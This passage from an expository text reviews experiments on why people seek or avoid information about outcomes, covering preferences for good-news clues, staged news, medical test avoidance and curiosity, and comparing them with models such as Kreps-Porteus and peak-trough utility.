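Meissner and Pfeiffer report a further problem for Kreps and Porteus's model and its relatives. These models tie the preferred timing of news to people's attitudes to risk and to moving consumption between dates, but they could not predict when participants wanted news about their consumption. A convex h can describe a preference for early news after we have observed it, but this does not show that the model could have predicted the preference.

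### Conclusive good news and conclusive bad news

Across the first two die experiments, 67% to 81% of participants preferred a good-news clue to the corresponding bad-news clue. Orhun said in the University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* that she had expected the opposite, because she doesn't like to get her hopes up and then be disappointed.

Kreps and Porteus's model can explain the majority's choice, but only for some curves h. With h(x) = x², either clue is worth 0.333. With h(x) = x³, the good-news clue is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (1/3)³ = 0.278 and the bad-news clue is worth 0.75 × (2/3)³ = 0.222. By contrast, Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that Ely, Frankel and Kamenica's theory of suspense and surprise predicts indifference at even odds, as does a theory by Kőszegi and Rabin in which people react to changes in their beliefs and dislike a fall more than they like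 an equal rise.

With a convex function, the full answer is worth at least as much as any clue, so no convex function explains why 30% of one group refused the full answer but only 13% of another refused the good-news clue. The second experiment gives more direct evidence because the same people made several choices. Of the 54 people who had turned down the full answer, 30 chose a good-news clue over a less informative clue that was equally reliable for winners and losers.

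Someone could make these choices if their belief term had the following values:

| Credence in winning | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the belief term | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 1 |

This person's expected utility is 0.55 with no clue, 0.5 with the full answer, 0.45 with the bad-news clue and 0.59 with the good-news clue. They are very reluctant to lose their last hope, so they accept only the good-news clue, which can't take it away. Masatlioglu and colleagues propose a belief term of this shape, concave below the prior and convex above it, for people who avoid most information.

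In *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis and obtained the same results, which also held up under other statistical tests. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but the reanalysis doesn't show whether other people have the same preference. Masatlioglu and colleagues report that new participants did show it in experiments by Nielsen and by Diecidue and colleagues, but that it disappeared when the choice was between compound lotteries.

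### News in stages

Maria, the job candidate with two rivals, could learn her own result right away or hear about one rival first. In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024) gave 125 University of Maryland students the same choice with boxes. Each student picked one of three boxes and won $10 if it held a prize.

In two of the four problems, the boxes opened one minute apart, and the student decided whether their own box would open first or last. If the student chose last and only one box held a prize, opening the first box either ruled out a win or raised the chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2. With two prizes, it either guaranteed a win or lowered the chance from 2/3 to 1/2. In the other two problems, all three boxes opened together, either at the start or at the end of a two-minute wait.

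The first row of the table gives the choices of students with a strict preference, and the other rows give the predictions of different theories.

| | One prize, boxes open in turn | Two prizes, boxes open in turn | All boxes open together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' choices | Own box last (61%) | Own box first (59%) | Early (65–66%) |
| Ordinary expected utility | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
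| Kreps and Porteus | Same choice as with two prizes | Same choice as with one prize | Early if h is convex |
| Dillenberger | Own box first, or indifferent | Own box first, or indifferent | Indifferent |
| Surprise | Own box last | Own box last | Indifferent |
| Peak-trough utility with a convex v and enough weight on the peak | Own box last | Own box first | Early |

Only peak-trough utility, which gives extra weight to the highest and lowest points on the path of beliefs, fits the whole first row. With one prize, waiting raises the average peak. With two prizes, waiting lowers the average low point from 0.44 to 0.39 and leaves the average peak unchanged, so a student who cares about peaks gains nothing by waiting.

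The most striking result is weaker when indifferent students are counted. The 61% who preferred to wait were 62 of the 102 students with a strict preference. Another 20 were indifferent, so only about half of all the students preferred to wait. Preferences also varied widely. Among students who were not indifferent throughout, Gul and colleagues classify 29% as thrill seekers, who want early news when it comes all at once but will wait for gradual good news. Another 22% wanted early news in all four problems, and 13% wanted late news in all four. Many preferences were strong enough that about a third of students in each problem refused to switch even for 50 cents.

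The students who waited in the one-prize problem chose conclusive bad news and partial good news, the kind of clue that most people in the die experiments liked less. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the students compared staged news with an immediate answer, while people in the die experiments compared two clues. But it is hard to explain both with one version of peak-trough utility. If v is linear, the students' choices in the staged problems require positive weights on both peaks and low points, whereas Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that preferring good-news clues at even odds requires the two weights to sum to zero or less. A curved v might do better, and the students' preference for early news when all the boxes open together requires one anyway. Masatlioglu and colleagues also point out that changing the number of prizes changes both the odds and the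 skewness, which makes it difficult to tell which mattered.

News about electric shocks was much less popular in stages. When 93 people could choose to see their five cards all at once or one every three minutes, about 90% chose all at once. Seeing the cards one at a time also meant waiting, so Falk and Zimmermann compare this figure with the 76% who preferred early to late news, and attribute the difference to a dislike of piecemeal information. Such a dislike fits Kőszegi and Rabin's theory and contradicts the idea that people enjoy suspense. The abstract of the published version, *Attention and Dread* (2024), no longer mentions the result.

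Two studies with money, by Zimmermann and by Nielsen, did not find the same aversion to gradual news. In Zimmermann's earlier experiment, which Gul and colleagues describe, three dice determined whether participants won. Only 45% wanted all three rolled on the first day, while 31% wanted one roll per day and 24% wanted all three on the third day. Perhaps some people like watching their chances of a prize develop but wouldn't like watching a shock approach.

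Whether people choose to learn news gradually or all at once may also depend on how hard the news is to process. *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* reports an experiment in which most people resolved uncertainty about an amount gradually but uncertainty about a probability all at once. Kreps and Porteus's model predicts no such difference. The proposed explanation is "process utility", which depends on how people handle information as well as on what they end up believing.

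### Paying for confidence in a decision

People also pay for information that won't change a decision they are about to make. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, found that participants would pay to learn how likely their choice was to be the best one, even though they would make the same choice anyway. This is like the agent that was 90% sure of the left door paying for a tip that was correct 80% of the time. At most, the tip would lower its credence in the left door to 0.69, so it would still open that door.

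Eliaz and Schotter attribute the demand for information that people cannot use to a "confidence effect", a desire to become more confident by ruling out bad news. Nobody can expect evidence to make them more confident on average, so the effect requires something like a utility term that is convex in beliefs.

### Refusing information that might help

Many people refuse medical information that might be useful. Falk and Zimmermann cite evidence from Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) that many people at risk of Huntington's disease prefer not to take the test for it. Masatlioglu and colleagues studied a similar choice in an online survey of 626 people aged 40 or over, whose average age was 53.

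The survey was about Alzheimer's disease. Everyone has two copies of a gene called APOE. One variant of the gene increases the risk of Alzheimer's, another decreases it, and a third is neutral. After learning this, the participants said whether they would take each of three saliva tests. One would detect only the protective variant, another only the risky variant, and the third would identify the variant of each copy.

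Of the participants, 28% refused the full test, 29% refused the risky-variant test and 24% refused the protective-variant test. Among those who refused the full test, 19% would take the protective-variant test and only 4% would take the risky-variant test. On average, these people wanted $40.20 to take the full test, $37.10 to learn about the risky variant and $29.40 to learn about the protective one. Those who accepted the full test would pay most for it ($26.30) and least for the protective-variant test ($20.40).

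Usefulness alone can't explain why anyone would accept the protective-variant test and refuse the full test when both were free. The protective-variant test is a garbling of the full test, so by Blackwell's theorem the full test is at least as useful for every purpose. A belief term that falls steeply near the worst belief fits these choices, as it did in the die experiment. The majority's choices contradict Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, but it may also describe some of the people who refuse.

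Worry about other people's reactions could have a similar effect. Someone who thought an insurer might see the result would have a practical reason to avoid learning about the risky variant. The survey also offered no real tests, so people may have misjudged what they would do.

In another online study by Masatlioglu and colleagues, 600 people took two short intelligence tests and guessed their rank among 100 participants. They then put four kinds of feedback in order of preference, knowing that the order would affect what they received. Someone who expected to rank 40th, for example, could learn whether they had ranked above 30th, whether they had ranked below 50th, both, or nothing.

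Of the participants, 82.2% preferred full feedback to none. Among the 107 who did not, two-thirds ranked receiving no feedback first, 24.3% ranked the good-news feedback first, and 8.4% the bad-news feedback. Even among the 493 who preferred full feedback, 20.9% liked the good-news version best. Like the result of the Alzheimer's survey, this is hard to explain by usefulness, since the full feedback included everything in the good-news version.

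### Habit, mistakes and relief

Early information is usually worth having, so people may ask for it out of habit even when they can't use it. The shock experiment's results at extreme odds fit this explanation, because people who were already 99.6% sure of the outcome had little left to learn. Habit could also explain a premium of 7.6 cents, only 1.5% of the raffle ticket's average value of $5. But a habit of getting as much information as possible can't explain why people preferred good-news clues to the full answer, or why half the students waited for their own box to open.

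Participants might also have wrongly believed that the information was useful. Masatlioglu and colleagues guarded against this by fixing the result in advance, testing whether people understood the instructions and showing them what each clue would imply. People who made this mistake should also have found the full answer most attractive. The mistake is a more serious possibility in Eliaz and Schotter's experiment, where people still had a decision to make. Eliaz and Schotter did, however, run further treatments to test other explanations.

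There is stronger evidence that people want information to make waiting easier. Falk and Zimmermann gave 60 people a quiz for four minutes, then asked when they wanted to know about the shocks. During the 12-minute wait, half would continue the quiz away from the shock device, and the other half would sit beside it with nothing to do. Of those with nothing to do, 80% wanted the news immediately, compared with just under half of those with the quiz.

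To test whether people had simply not wanted an interruption during the quiz, the experimenters repeated the procedure with 58 people and a €2 lottery instead of shocks. Immediate news was the choice of 69% with the quiz and 62% without it, so the quiz didn't reduce demand for information in general. It seems to have reduced demand for news about the shocks by making it easier not to think about them. Golman and Loewenstein's theory, in which utility depends on attention as well as beliefs, predicts this result. The other models that Falk and Zimmermann tested don't include attention.

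Relief from waiting can't be the only motive, since the students who chose to open their own box last made their wait longer. Eliaz and Schotter's experiment also involved little waiting. According to Masatlioglu and colleagues, its design removed the delay in which people hope or worry, and its participants' preference for early news after a decision was much weaker than in other studies.

### Knowledge or feeling

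The experiments show that many people care what they believe while they wait, which is different from valuing knowledge for itself. Everyone in the experiments with the covered die, the boxes and the shocks found out the result within the hour. The magazine reader, who gains 5 if she ends up knowing how full the jar is, wouldn't care whether she learned it now or in 30 minutes. A choice between early and late news therefore can't detect her kind of interest, only whether someone values having the answer in the meantime.

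The preference for good-news clues is evidence of a different motive. Someone who valued knowledge for itself would want to learn of a loss as much as a win, unless they had another reason to care more about one answer. People who accept good news and refuse bad news about the same question probably want to keep hoping. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) likewise explain differences in people's curiosity by the utility of anticipating an outcome. The values that fitted a person's choices were consistent for information about gains and losses, which suggests a stable trait.

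The intelligence study comes closer to testing the value of knowledge, because people who chose no feedback would not find out their rank later. About 58% of participants put full feedback first. They may have wanted to know their rank for its own sake, but they may also have hoped to feel proud or thought the result would be useful.

Curiosity about neutral facts is better evidence, since neither answer is good or bad news. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, by Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, reports five experiments with 2,361 people, covering both neutral questions and questions about the participants themselves. Demand for information rose when it seemed more important, even if it was useless for any decision. Demand also rose when the question had come up more recently, and when people expected better news about themselves. The first result is what we would expect if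 people value some answers for their own sake. The second suggests that this interest depends on attention and may fade, which fits Grimm's comparison of curiosity to thirst.

We could find out whether the patient wanted knowledge or calm by giving her a tranquilliser that removed her anxiety without changing her credences. The quiz in the shock experiment was a crude substitute for such a drug, since it distracted people without telling them anything. With the quiz, the share who chose to find out early fell from 80% to just under half, which suggests that about a third of the participants had wanted the news mainly to stop dreading the shocks. The quiz may not have completely distracted those who still chose to find out early, so we can't conclude that they valued the knowledge for itself.
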